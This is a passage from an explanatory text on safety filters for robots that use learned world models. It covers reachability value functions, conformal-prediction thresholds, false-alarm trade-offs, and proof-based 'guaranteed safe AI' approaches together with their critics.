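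A safety filter accounts for this by estimating whether the agent can still avoid failure. Let z be the world model's compact code for the situation, f(z, a) its prediction for action a, and ℓ(z) a learned score that is negative when z is a failure. The filter's value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a))}.

A negative V(z) means that failure has happened or that, according to the model, no sequence of actions can prevent it. The filter allows the policy's action if the predicted next value is above a safety margin, and otherwise uses the action with the highest value instead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned such a filter from camera images and used it to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. The method doesn't require equations for the spill, but the filter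 can't protect against a hazard that the code z leaves out.

### Setting the threshold

A filter needs a threshold for how much predicted risk is too much, and conformal prediction can set one from recorded cases. Suppose engineers have 99 recorded actions that led to harm, and the risk score the filter gave each one. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and block every action with that score or higher. A new harmful action is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it scores below the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time.

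The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, but it assumes that the new harmful cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones, roughly meaning that they come from the same mix of situations. A new policy, a new kitchen or the filter's own interventions can change that mix. Successive frames of one accident do not count as separate cases. The 5 per cent is an average, so the filter could still miss every accident of a rare type.

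The guarantee also requires at least 19 real examples of harm for a miss rate of 5 per cent, and at least 999 for 0.1 per cent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses conformal prediction to decide when the world model is too uncertain to trust, and its filter steers the robot away from such situations.

The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms. If we treat task failures as hazards, VLAW's results illustrate the trade-off. Adding the policy's own attempts to the model's training data reduced missed failures from 11 to 1 out of 20, but raised false alarms from 2 to 4 out of 30.

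Even the better model would be hard to use where harm is rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a filter with these error rates would block nine or ten of them, along with about 1,300 safe ones. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the filter would then miss more dangerous actions.

A robot can also check the model's prediction after it acts. Check-VLA compares predicted transitions with observed ones. If the model predicts that a cup will rise with the gripper but the camera shows it still on the table, the robot can stop before it moves to the shelf and opens its hand. This can reveal errors that the model could not detect in advance, but it can't undo harm the action has already caused, such as a spill. A mismatch can also come from a harmless change, such as in the lighting, so this check needs a threshold too.

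### Proofs that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger form of assurance with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

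Such a proof might establish that a policy causes harm within H steps with probability at most ε in the model. To apply it to the real world, engineers also need a limit on the model's error. If δ is again the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, the real probability of harm is at most

ε + Hδ.

With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is 0.011. If δ is 0.01 instead, the limit is above 1, so the proof gives no guarantee.

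Critics doubt that anyone can establish such a small δ for the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. One reply is that the model need not be exact if it covers a wide enough range of possibilities. For example, it could include every cup weight between 100 and 500 grams, and the verifier could require the action to be safe for all of them. The robot could also switch to a simple backup controller whenever an observation falls outside the predicted range. However, the verifier may then reject many useful actions, and the backup controller must also be safe.

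The specification is also hard to write, because "cause no harm" is not a mathematical statement about a robot's surroundings. Supporters can reply that a specification only has to cover particular harms, such as pressing on a person with more than a certain force, rather than all human values. Narrow rules are easier to verify but leave gaps. For example, a limit on force near people would not have stopped the robot from closing the laptop on the scissors.

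The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on this approach in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Proofs are most practical when the dynamics are simple and known, as with the braking car, where a few lines of arithmetic show that it can stop from 4 metres away but not from 3. The video models that robot researchers use in 2026 are far from meeting the requirement. Evaluations of them report average agreement with real trials but give no value of δ that holds for every state and action. In Scardecchia and Yang's tests, reducing the number of denoising steps reversed the ranking of two policies whose real success rates differed by 50 points.
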